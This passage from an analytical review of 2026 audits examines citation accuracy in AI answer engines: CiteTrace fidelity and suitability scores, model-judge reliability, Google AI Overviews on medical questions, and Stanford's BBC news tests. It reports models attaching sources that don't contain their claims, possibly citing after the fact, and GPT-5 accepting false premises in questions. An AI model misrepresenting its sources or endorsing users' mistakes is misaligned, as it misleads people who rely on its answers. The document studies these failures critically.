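| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

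A hundred specialists, ten for each subject, rated the same combinations, and their consensus always differed from the table by less than two points. But the score depends on the category of the source rather than the quality of the individual page, so a careful doctor's blog gets a 1 and an outdated government page gets a 5. The table also uses the subject of the page, although Seo and colleagues say suitability depends on the question. If a model cites a lifestyle blog to answer a question about a drug, and the judge classifies the blog under everyday life, the citation scores 4.

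In medicine, law and finance, 38.3 percent of citations failed on suitability, compared with 21.1 percent elsewhere. The gap is partly due to the table, which sets a higher standard for those subjects. It still matters because those are the subjects where a bad source can do the most harm.

For fidelity, the judge chose one of five labels.

| Label | Relation between text and page | Share of citations | Counts as a failure? |
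|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the main claim | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified | The text is more certain or more general than the page | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| Misattributed | The page has only related material | 6.1% | Yes |
| Fabricated | The main claim is not on the page | 24.5% | Yes |

The cut-off is strange, because a citation does not count as a failure when the cited page argues the opposite of the claim. Including those citations would raise the rate slightly, to 31.7 percent, and including amplified claims as well would raise it to 38.8 percent.

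The label "fabricated" also sounds worse than it is, because a true claim can get it. In one published example, Grok correctly described the layers of an image-recognition model called YOLO v1 but linked to a tutorial that doesn't mention them. In another, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4 percent of people infected with Covid-19 "did not die" and cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which works out to a survival rate of about 99.4 percent. The judge called the claim fabricated because neither the percentage nor GPT-5's comment on it appears on the page. A human reader might well have accepted the number. Rules like this could make a model that calculates from official statistics score as less faithful than one that repeats a blog.

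### How far to trust a model judge

CiteTrace used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as its judge. To test it, Seo and colleagues had three people label 200 citations for fidelity and compared the majority label with the judge's. The two labels matched for 90.5 percent of the citations.

Some matches would occur by chance, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Chance alone would produce about 33 percent agreement here, so the judge achieved 57.5 of the 67 percentage points available above chance, a kappa of about 0.86. That is very good, and about as high as the agreement among the people.

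DeepTRACE used GPT-5, a much stronger model, but reports weaker agreement. Two annotators checked 100 pairs, and the correlation between their labels and the judge's was 0.62. If half the pairs were supported, a correlation of 0.62 would mean the judge and the annotators disagreed on about one pair in five. With only 100 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.73. In a later version of the paper, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues add that they treat the judge's output as descriptive, not as ground truth. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues go further and question whether a model judge alone is reliable.

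A judge that is usually right can still distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a judge wrongly fails one in ten good citations and wrongly passes one in ten bad ones. Because good citations are more common, it would wrongly fail more citations than it wrongly passes, and a measured failure rate of 30.6 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 26 percent. Seo and colleagues accept that a different judge might change their absolute numbers, and present the comparisons between models as their main result.

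The judge's scores don't seem to be biased towards models from its own company, since the two OpenAI models were among the three worst for fidelity.

Agreement with human annotators also tests only the judging step. The annotators probably saw the same extracted sentences and downloaded text as the judge. If so, their agreement shows that the judge read the material well, but not that the program picked the right sentences or saved the whole page.

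### Fidelity against suitability

The models that did best on fidelity mostly did poorly on suitability, and vice versa. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of fidelity failures (12.3 percent), but 30.1 percent of its citations went to unsuitable sources. Only 8.0 percent of GPT-5's citations went to unsuitable sources, but 42.3 percent failed on fidelity.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Citations to official bodies | Citations to blogs and social media |
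|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 11.8% | 34.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| Sonar (Perplexity) | 34.1% | 30.0% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 19.8% | 26.7% |
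| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.3% | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The last two columns explain the suitability scores. GPT-5 took 42 percent of its citations from official bodies and 5 percent from blogs, while the Claude models took about 12 percent from official bodies and a third from blogs. Company pages made up roughly a fifth of the citations for every model.

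For example, Claude Haiku answered a question about exercising after giving blood with an accurate statement from a fitness app's blog. The statement scored 5 for fidelity and 1 for suitability. GPT-5's claim about Covid-19 survival scored 1 for fidelity and 5 for suitability.

Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off, but the table gives only limited support for that. The two failure rates have a correlation of about −0.67 across the ten models, but almost none across the six from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, where suitability failures stay between 30 and 34 percent while fidelity failures range from 12 to 34 percent. The pattern therefore depends on the OpenAI and xAI models. Sonar Reasoning Pro also had about half as many fidelity failures as Sonar, with almost no loss of suitability, so a model can improve on one without getting much worse on the other.

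Part of the gap may also come from how the audit collected the text. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the program took the last two sentences before each citation marker. The first of those sentences may be unrelated to the link, which makes a failure more likely. For Anthropic and Google, the program used a block of text that the API returns with each link. Anthropic calls this field "cited_text". In the paper's only printed example from a Claude model, the one about giving blood, the field repeats the blog's sentence word for word after the opening "Basically".

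If that field generally holds the page's own words, the judge was comparing Claude's sources with themselves. The low failure rates of the two Claude models would then be weak evidence of how accurately Claude's answers report their sources. The extraction method can't explain all the differences, since Sonar Reasoning Pro had a low rate under the two-sentence method. But the contrast between Claude and GPT-5, the paper's main illustration of the trade-off, is weaker than it looks until someone repeats the comparison with sentences taken from Claude's answers.

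### What providers explain

According to the paper's abstract, differences between providers explain 88 to 96 percent of the variance in citation quality. These percentages apply only to differences between the ten models' average scores, which the calculation divides into differences between companies and differences between two models from the same company. The company accounts for 96 percent of the differences in average suitability and alignment, and for 88 percent in fidelity. The percentages do not mean that a reader who knows which company made a model can predict nearly everything about its citations.

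Most of the variation is between citations by the same model, which may report one page faithfully and make up a claim about the next. Based on the paper's sums of squares and standard deviations, differences between companies account for about 7 percent of the variation between individual citations in fidelity, 4 percent in suitability and 0.3 percent in alignment.

The 88 to 96 percent is also less striking compared with chance. With two models from each of five companies, company would account for about 44 percent of the differences between models on average even if those differences were random. The real share is well above that, and most of the pairs are similar. The two Claude models differ by less than one point on fidelity and by 1.6 points on suitability. Perplexity's pair is the clear exception, with a fidelity failure rate of 34.1 percent for Sonar and 18.0 percent for Sonar Reasoning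 Pro.

Seo and colleagues suspect that the cause is the search systems that a company's models share. In this audit, models from the same company also shared an extraction method, and the calculation can't separate its effect from the effects of anything else they have in common.

### How errors add up within an answer

A modest failure rate per citation can still affect most answers, because an answer usually has several citations. If each citation has a 30.6 percent chance of failing on fidelity, and failures are independent, the probability that an answer with *n* citations has no failures is 0.694ⁿ. The 112,000 answers had 761,495 scored citations, an average of 6.8 each. Since 0.694 to the power of 6.8 is about 0.08, about 92 percent of answers would contain at least one failure.

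Only 86,788 answers had any scored citations. They averaged 8.8 each, so the formula predicts that 96 percent of them would have a fidelity failure. The paper's results for the ten models imply that only about 75 percent did. One reason for the gap is that failures cluster in certain answers. When asked how much vitamin A fish oil contains, Sonar failed on seven of its eight citations and Claude Sonnet on none of its five. The other reason is that a few long answers with many citations raise the average without making a failure more likely in the short ones.

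The paper's broader headline figure counts every answer in which at least one citation fails on any of the three scores. It ranges from 71.3 percent of answers for Claude Haiku to 96.1 percent for Grok with reasoning, and averages about 88 percent. According to the abstract, "up to 96% of users" encounter such a citation, while the introduction gives up to 90 percent. The 96 percent matches the detailed results, and the 90 percent may be left over from an earlier draft. Both figures describe the worst model's answers rather than users, because the study did not include any users.

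Models that cite more also do worse on this measure. The two Claude models have nearly the same failure rates per citation, but Claude Sonnet averages 12.7 scored citations per answer and Claude Haiku 5.3. As a result, 89.5 percent of Sonnet's answers contain at least one failure, compared with 71.3 percent of Haiku's. This difference matters to someone who relies on the whole answer, but someone who checks one link faces about the same risk with either model.

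### Pages that the software could not read

CiteTrace's program downloaded only 58.3 percent of the 396,670 different web addresses that the models cited. Those pages account for 63.2 percent of citations. Many sites block automated visitors, and the program couldn't process PDFs. DeepTRACE couldn't read about 15 percent of pages. Both audits excluded the pages they couldn't read from their failure rates.

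Because so many pages are missing, the fidelity failure rate in CiteTrace could range from 19 percent, if every unread citation were good, to 57 percent, if every one were bad. For suitability, the range is 17 to 55 percent. Neither extreme is realistic, but the true rates depend on what the missing pages were like.

Seo and colleagues claim that all their rates are lower bounds, so the true rates are at least as high. Their argument is reasonable for suitability. The program couldn't read 68 percent of forum addresses and 55 percent of those on blogs and social media, and such pages score badly in medicine, law and finance. But forums pass in the other seven subjects and get top marks in programming, so including the missing ones would often have lowered the failure rate. Including the missing PDFs would have lowered it too. They make up about a quarter of the unread citations, and many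 are research papers or official documents, which usually score well. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out PDFs inflates the suitability failure rate, yet they still call it a lower bound. It may be one for medicine, law and finance, but the paper doesn't establish this for the whole dataset.

The argument does not hold for fidelity, according to the paper's own evidence. Seo and colleagues find that the three kinds of failure are statistically independent, since citations fail on all three scores exactly as often (0.42 percent) as they would by chance. If so, knowing that many missing pages were forums and blogs does not help determine whether the models reported them accurately. Several features of the method could also make the measured rate too high. Apart from the two-sentence extracts, the program kept only the first 50,000 characters of a page, so a claim that appears further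 down a long report would count as fabricated.

Dead links are a better reason to treat the reported failure rate as a lower bound, because a reader can't verify a claim on a page that doesn't open. The Stanford audit counted such links as giving no support. Seo and colleagues list 75,926 "phantom" citations, which they describe as links that never worked, and report rates of 14 to 16 percent for Google's two models and 2 to 5 percent for the others. Counting these as failures would raise the overall fidelity failure rate from 30.6 to about 37 percent.

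However, that total exactly equals the sum of three categories in the paper's list of download problems: empty responses, menu or login pages, and addresses whose domain no longer works (only 2,009 citations). An empty response may just mean that a site refused to serve the program, so many of the "phantom" pages probably open normally in a browser. One link that really was dead came from GPT-5 and pointed to a US government climate assessment, on a domain that had shut down in June 2025, nine months before the test.

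## Google's AI Overviews and medical answers

Google's AI Overviews have about 2.5 billion monthly users, who see them without having chosen to use an answer assistant. The EBU left them out of its study, and neither DeepTRACE nor CiteTrace tested them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited pages failed to support 11 percent of the claims in answers to popular searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern University audit of medical answers in AI Overviews, estimates that about 43 percent of cited statements lacked support.

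The medical questions also let Agnoli and colleagues test whether answers with better citations are more accurate, which most citation audits can't do. They took the questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for chatbots in which physicians wrote what a good answer to each question should and shouldn't contain.

### Which pages the Overviews cited

HealthBench has 5,000 realistic conversations. Agnoli and colleagues kept 3,611 that were in English and about a health problem, and dropped administrative tasks such as writing a patient note. Between September 16 and 18, 2026, they sent the questions word for word to Google through SerpAPI, a service that returns search results to software. Google produced an AI Overview for 96.4 percent of them.

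Few people search with questions like these. The median question had 31 words, the longest had 899, and well over a thousand were conversations of several turns, each of which the researchers joined into a single query. As a check, they repeated the main analyses on 1,714 single-turn questions of no more than 44 words, and most results barely changed.

For each question, the researchers also recorded the first five ordinary results, excluding videos. The Overviews cited only 44.4 percent of these pages, although those with sources cited an average of 8.5, enough to include all five. Commercial publishers made up a larger share of the Overviews' citations than of the ordinary results. WebMD supplied 2.0 percent of the citations and 1.4 percent of the results, while Cleveland Clinic supplied 4.7 percent of the citations and 8.0 percent of the results. The US National Institutes of Health supplied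 about 12 percent of both. The ordinary results scored slightly better on four of six standard criteria for health websites, such as whether a page names a qualified author.

Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in *Sources of Truth*, for which they manually entered mental health questions into three products. AI Overviews' citations in English were most often to commercial health sites (25.7 percent), while ChatGPT most often cited government sites and Perplexity most often cited academic ones.

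Xu and colleagues seem to contradict this, reporting that AI Overviews cite more credible websites than the first page of results does. Agnoli and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a coarser measure of quality, but the choice of comparison probably matters at least as much. Half the links on the first pages that Xu and colleagues collected went to platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. The Overviews lose their advantage when compared with the top five links alone, averaging 0.734 for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, while those links average 0.740. In both studies, Google's first few results are at least slightly better than the sources the Overview cites.

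### How many statements had support

Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet point in an Overview as one statement, together with the links Google attached to it. They used HallOumi, an open-source classifier that compares generated text with source documents, to estimate the probability that each overlapping stretch of a cited page supported each sentence. A sentence passed if the probability reached 50 percent for any stretch, and a statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. This rule is lenient, since a two-sentence paragraph with one unsupported sentence would pass.

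One answer that failed was to a parent who asked whether she should call a doctor after her child bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for it contained that instruction. HallOumi and the human coders both classified the statement as unsupported.

| Statements in the Overviews | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, and a cited page supports it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
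| Cited, but no cited page supports it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Cited, but undecided because a page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

Only the first two rows count towards the support rate, which comes to 47.1 percent. HallOumi was stricter than people, however. Two coders checked 100 statements between them and judged 67 to be supported. HallOumi passed 51 of those 67, which gives it a sensitivity of 76.1 percent, and correctly rejected 30 of the other 33, a specificity of 90.9 percent. Agnoli and colleagues used these two figures to correct the observed rate, with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests:

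- Corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
- (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The formula is easier to follow in reverse. If 567 of 1,000 statements really have support, HallOumi passes 76.1 percent of them, or 432, and wrongly passes 9.1 percent of the other 433, or 39. The total is 471 of 1,000, which is the rate it reported.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
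|---|---|---|
| Cited statements with support | 47.1% | 56.7% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 46.1–48.2% | 45.3–68.6% |
| Cited statements without support | 52.9% | 43.3% |

The corrected figure is closer to what a person would find, but it is much less precise because the sensitivity and specificity were estimated from only 100 statements, each judged by one coder. The true support rate could plausibly be anywhere from under half to over two thirds.

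Unreadable pages add further uncertainty. The count included a statement with an unreadable page only if another page supported it, which biases the rate in Google's favor. The uncorrected support rate of 47.1 percent would fall to 38.8 percent if all 2,618 undecided statements were unsupported, and rise to 56.5 percent if all were supported.

These rates exclude factual statements that had no citation, which made up 20.8 percent of all statements and about a quarter of the factual ones. If we include those statements and leave out the undecided ones, about 40 percent of factual statements had a supporting citation after correction. This is the closest figure to the Stanford audit's citation recall, though that audit judged single sentences.

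### Riskier questions and missing citations

Some of the uncited statements came from the 327 Overviews (9.4 percent) that had no sources. These were most common for high-risk questions. HealthBench doesn't rate risk, so Agnoli and colleagues grouped its themes by risk themselves. They counted a question as high-risk if it involved a possible emergency or if an oversimplified answer could leave out something crucial to a health decision.

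| Overviews with no sources | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 6.4% | 8.1% | 17.6% |
| Single-turn questions of up to 44 words | 4.3% | 6.5% | 7.5% |

Much of the pattern seems to come from the length and form of the questions. Those with an uncited Overview averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 for the rest. The gap between low and high risk is 11 points overall but only about three among short questions. The main figure therefore overstates the chance of an unsourced answer for someone who types a few words about chest pain and understates it for someone who describes their symptoms at length.

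SerpAPI could in principle have failed to capture the missing sources, but Nguyen and colleagues, whose annotators looked at the real product, also found no citations in 7.1 percent of AI Overviews. About a third of those answered questions in Hindi. Xu and colleagues, who used mostly short searches, found at least one citation in every Overview they collected.

### Why the other study found 11 percent

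Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches from Google's public lists of trending queries in the United States. AI Overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of all searches and 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and check each claim against the cited pages.

| | Trending searches | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | March 13–April 21 | September 16–18 |
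| Typical subject | Sport (about half of searches) | A patient's problem |
| AI Overviews | 7,583 | 3,481 |
| Unit | A claim with a single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages that can support it | Any page the Overview cites | Only pages attached to that statement |
| Model judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi |
| Without support | 11.0% | 52.9%, or 43.3% corrected |

The rule about pages is probably one of the main reasons for the gap. If an Overview lists pages A and B but cites A for a fact that appears only on B, the claim passes in the spring study and fails in the September one. DeepTRACE also distinguished answers that cite the wrong page from answers with no evidence. The 11 percent therefore covers claims that a reader couldn't verify even after opening every link in the Overview, while the 43 percent covers those that a reader couldn't verify by opening only the links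 beside the statement.

Splitting text into single facts also produces many easy claims. The software extracted 13 claims from one short Overview about the 2026 draft of American football players, including that the draft is a three-day event. An Overview can get one important detail wrong and still have 12 of 13 claims supported. The spring results look worse when measured by whole Overviews, since only 41.9 percent had support for every claim.

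The medical subject doesn't explain the difference by itself. Health answers in the spring study had the highest support of any category, at 94.8 percent of claims, though the sample was only 74 Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point to the complexity of their questions. Support did fall as complexity rose, but it was only 52.2 percent, uncorrected, for the least complex questions and 49.9 percent for the short ones. An earlier evaluation by Oumi, HallOumi's developer, used the same classifier and found 67 percent support in AI Overviews, as The New York Times reported in April 2026. Simpler questions could account for only about five of the 20 percentage points between 47 and 67. Both research teams have released their data, so someone could rescore one study's answers by the other's rules to measure how much of the gap the method causes.

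Of the 11 percent of claims that were unsupported, most (7.0 percent of all claims) gave details that no cited page mentioned, such as AXS selling tickets for the Coachella festival. In another 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted the claim. For example, one Overview described Artemis II as a mission to orbit the Moon, but according to its source the spacecraft would only loop around it. In the last 1.4 percent, the cited pages conflicted with each other. The 11 percent figure itself has errors in both directions.

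Some of these claims may have had support that the software missed. It didn't read social media or video pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Many weather answers also failed because the forecast pages had changed before the software saved them. The rate may also be too low, since a human check of 40 claims that the judge had passed found two that it had graded too leniently. If both should have counted as unsupported, the overall rate would be about 15.5 percent.

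Google describes AI Overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results", and says they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". Xu and colleagues quote both claims and conclude that the product is better than its critics often say and worse than Google suggests. That seems fair for popular searches, but for the long medical questions, nearly a third of cited statements are unsupported by their cited pages even at the top of the corrected interval.

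### Medical citations from other models

Earlier medical audits found similar problems outside Google. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built software called SourceCheckup and used it to check seven language models' answers to 800 common medical questions, covering about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements had no support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one statement that wasn't fully supported. Across the seven models, 50 to 90 percent of responses were not fully supported. Doctors who independently checked the software's judgments broadly agreed with them.

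Xu and colleagues cite the study as finding that 50 to 90 percent of "response statements" were not fully supported, but that range is for whole responses. A response counts as not fully supported if even one of its statements isn't supported.

Web search had mostly solved the separate problem of broken links. In Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an article on an earlier version of the same research, four of five models often gave web addresses that didn't work. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first, didn't have this problem, but up to 30 percent of its statements still lacked support.

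Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, found an even wider gap between existence and support in biomedical research. OpenBioRQ is a set of 12,553 research questions that scientists have not yet settled, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. Three open models could search ten biomedical databases before answering. Of the 4,863 citations they gave, only about 35, or 0.7 percent, were invented. (Jeong's first check had found more than ten times as many, because it counted pages that temporarily refused the software as missing.)

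GLM-5.1, one of the three models, then judged whether the real papers supported the claims, its own citations included.

| Model | Real citations | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

The 37.4 percent figure mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72 percent of the citations. It is also probably too low, because the judge read only titles and abstracts, and a paper can support a detail that its abstract leaves out. The share with no support was similar (16.1 percent) when Jeong gave the judge the full text of 149 papers, but it fell to 10.6 percent with a different judge, and a few non-expert human checkers flagged even fewer. No medical experts have checked the labels. The safest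 reading is that between one in ten and one in six of the real citations did not support the claim, and that many more supported only part of it.

The reference answers that Jeong had a language model write for the same questions did far worse. Nearly all of their citations existed, but in a sample of about 360, some 74 percent did not support the claim they were cited for. Jeong therefore didn't use these answers as a standard for correct citation.

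In one case from the audit, a model wrote that a Covid-19 vaccine remained about 91 percent effective against symptomatic disease, but linked to an eye study that doesn't mention a vaccine. The link was the only error, since the figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text.

### Were better-supported answers more accurate?

If such cases are common, the quality of an answer's citations may be a poor guide to the quality of its advice. Agnoli and colleagues could test this with HealthBench's scoring rules. An answer might earn seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. GPT-4.1 graded each Overview with the links removed. On a sample of answers that physicians had graded, it agreed with the physicians slightly better than they agreed with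 each other.

The Overviews received 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89 percent of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that nearly half of their content was false. The rubrics were also designed for chatbots, whose answers tend to be longer. In possible emergencies, 94.9 percent of Overviews directed the user to care with appropriate urgency.

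Outright errors were less common but serious. For 2,065 of the Overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of those Overviews made at least one such claim. That is about 13 percent of all the graded Overviews, but the physicians had named no such claims to check for in the Overviews outside the 2,065.

Agnoli and colleagues compared each Overview's combined score for accuracy and completeness with the share of its cited statements that its sources supported. The correlation was 0.01 for both the combined score and accuracy alone. Overviews with no sources scored 40.4 percent and those with sources 39.2 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

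The paper offers three possible explanations:

- The web pages may be out of date, or experts may not agree on the advice. An Overview can then report its source faithfully and still disappoint a physician.
- Gemini, the model behind AI Overviews, may answer mainly from its training, so that the retrieved pages contribute little to accuracy.
- Google's system may write the answer first and then look for pages that match it (after-the-fact citation).

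The second and third explanations can easily both be true, because a model that answers from memory still has to get its links from somewhere. Agnoli and colleagues say they can't tell the explanations apart without comparing Gemini's answers with and without search.

Jeong ran that comparison on other models. GPT-5.5 met the required standard on 66.7 percent of the hardest research questions with its search tools and 60.8 percent without them. GLM-5.1 met it on 26.6 percent with tools and 30.8 percent without. Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage because the confidence intervals overlap. But overlap is a poor test, and chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.5's only about one time in forty. Still, both models evidently relied mostly on memory. That makes the second explanation plausible for Gemini, although Jeong's scoring rewarded answers for giving evidence and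 admitting uncertainty on open questions, not for correct medical advice.

A simpler explanation is that the physicians' scores depend mostly on what an Overview leaves out, while a support rate covers only the statements it includes. An Overview with two well-sourced sentences gets full marks for support but very few for completeness. A closer test would be whether the harmful claims physicians warned about were more likely than other statements to lack a supporting page.

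The measurements are also noisy. The average Overview had only about four statements that HallOumi could score, and the classifier's labels differed from people's on about one in five. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so it could hide a weak relationship but is unlikely to hide a strong one. The short questions did show a weak correlation (0.06). The comparison with unsourced Overviews is less reliable, because those came disproportionately from high-risk questions, which scored better on average. Given that mix, the unsourced Overviews should have scored roughly four points higher than the sourced ones, but they scored only about one point higher.

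### What a reader can learn by checking the links

Agnoli and colleagues recommend teaching people to check AI health advice against the cited pages. However, their results suggest that readers who kept only the Overviews fully supported by those pages would end up with answers that physicians rate about the same as the rest, which limits how much checking can achieve.

Checking is more useful for a single claim. The parent who opened the links about her child's bumped head would find no instruction to keep the child awake. The advice might still be sound, but she would know that those pages don't support it and could ask a doctor. Finding the instruction there would have been less informative, because the page itself could be outdated, as in the first explanation. A correlation across whole Overviews also doesn't show that an unsupported statement is as likely to be true as a supported one.

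Opening the pages may also help readers find information the Overviews left out. Most of the points the Overviews lost were for omissions. The summaries averaged 283 words in the audit, and a full article on head injuries has more room for warning signs, but a reader who searches the page only for the sentence in question would miss them.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, points out that a page can also be inadequate for what the reader plans to do, even if it supports the claim. Whether it is adequate depends on both the page and the patient. An article about minor bumps could fully support an Overview's advice to rest at home but be the wrong article for a child who has been vomiting since falling.

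## The 2026 tests of news and election answers

Most of the 2026 tests of news and election answers measured whether the answers were correct. Fewer examined the citations, and those that did mostly recorded which sites the chatbots linked to, without checking whether the linked pages contained the claims. The error rates from these tests therefore measure factual errors, not unsupported citations.

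### Same-day news in six languages

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford-led test of six chatbots, run from February 9 to 22, 2026, on news that was typically less than a day old. Each day, the team collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service in that service's language. The services publish in English (for the US and Canada), Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and employ local journalists instead of translating an English feed. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a place or the exact words of a quotation. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions with web search on, for a total of 12,600 answers.

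The last column of the table comes from a smaller test, described below, in which each question contained a false detail. The BBC figures for the two Gemini models are from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two members of the team.

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers with a link | Answers with a BBC link | Correct despite a false detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
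| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | 6.9% | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 28.5% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | 4.1% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.2% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% | Not tested |

Four of the six models answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly, which is impressive for events that happened after their training ended. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, 0.6 points ahead of Grok 4, but it had also written the questions, so its lead is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

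Multiple choice makes the task easier. Guessing gets one question in five right, and with web search switched off, models still got 51 to 61 percent of the US and Canadian questions right. Suzgun and colleagues therefore tested the chatbots on the April 6 questions both with and without the answer options. Accuracy fell from 86.9 percent to about 71 percent when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

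The paper's abstract gives a loss of 11 to 13 points for the best systems, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. These two models lost the least, and Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of that day's 150 questions. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, lost 22 points. People don't ordinarily give a chatbot five options to choose from, so the free answers are the better guide, although they cover a single day and three language models graded them. As in CiteTrace, the queries went through the companies' APIs rather than the consumer apps.

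### Why the Hindi answers were worse

Accuracy was 79.3 percent in Hindi and between 88.9 and 91.3 percent in the other five languages. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, although the models write it fluently. Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the search.

One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7 percent. According to Stanford HAI, the model found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10 percent. The test counts this as an error because the answer differs from the BBC article. But the answer matches the page the model found, so a grounding audit would pass it if it linked to that page. The answer may also be correct, since the two figures differ in scope and date.

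To find out how common such cases were, the team had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The last row below combines two of the paper's categories.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing sufficiently relevant | 38.8% |
| The search found a relevant page with different details | 32.7% |
| The format of the answer prevented scoring | 9.2% |
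| The model overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model confused the time frame or dropped a qualifier | 3.3% |

The first two rows add up to 71.5 percent, and Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is retrieval, not reasoning. The exact share is uncertain because all three judges agreed on the cause of only 54.5 percent of the errors, and in 9.4 percent each chose a different cause. Suzgun and colleagues also concede that the model is partly responsible for choosing the search words and the sources. Still, only 49 of the 12,600 answers were wrong because the model had misread the right source.

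Two features of the test may have widened the Hindi gap. BBC Hindi publishes more of the local, transport and education stories that chatbots handle badly in every language. The team also searched from servers in the United States, where a Hindi query may return more English pages than it would in India.

### Which sites the chatbots cited

Every model was prompted to cite its sources, but Grok 4, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Pro gave no link in roughly one answer in seven. Models that cited more often weren't reliably more accurate. The rank correlation between citation frequency and accuracy was 0.31 across the six models, which could easily be due to chance.

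Most answers did not link to the BBC, the source of every question. Claude never did, yet it got 90 percent right, so other pages must have carried most of the same facts. The BBC blocks AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that scrape its site. A low share of BBC links may mean that a company respects those restrictions, and Grok's high share may mean that xAI is less careful about them. The Gemini figures could be too low because Google's API returns redirect links, and the team's software couldn't tell where they led.

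English Wikipedia was the most cited site overall, and for Hindi questions it came ahead of every Hindi news outlet. The margin was small, with English Wikipedia receiving 3.1 percent of the citations for Hindi questions and Aaj Tak, a mainly Hindi-language outlet, receiving 2.2 percent. Suzgun and colleagues see English Wikipedia's ranking as a sign that chatbots report non-English news from an English-language perspective. Comparing single sites can't show whether English pages as a group outnumbered Hindi ones. The sailors example is better evidence of an English-language perspective, though it is one case.

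### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news, so the team also tested four of the chatbots on questions in which they had changed one detail. One question was about Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. It asked what percentage of the plan's policies the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave 53 percent but credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that answered 53 percent without comment would have confirmed the user's misattribution.

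Grok 4 still got 70 percent right, while GPT-5 got 19 percent, barely better than guessing among six options. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro noticed it most often, accepting it 20 percent of the time.

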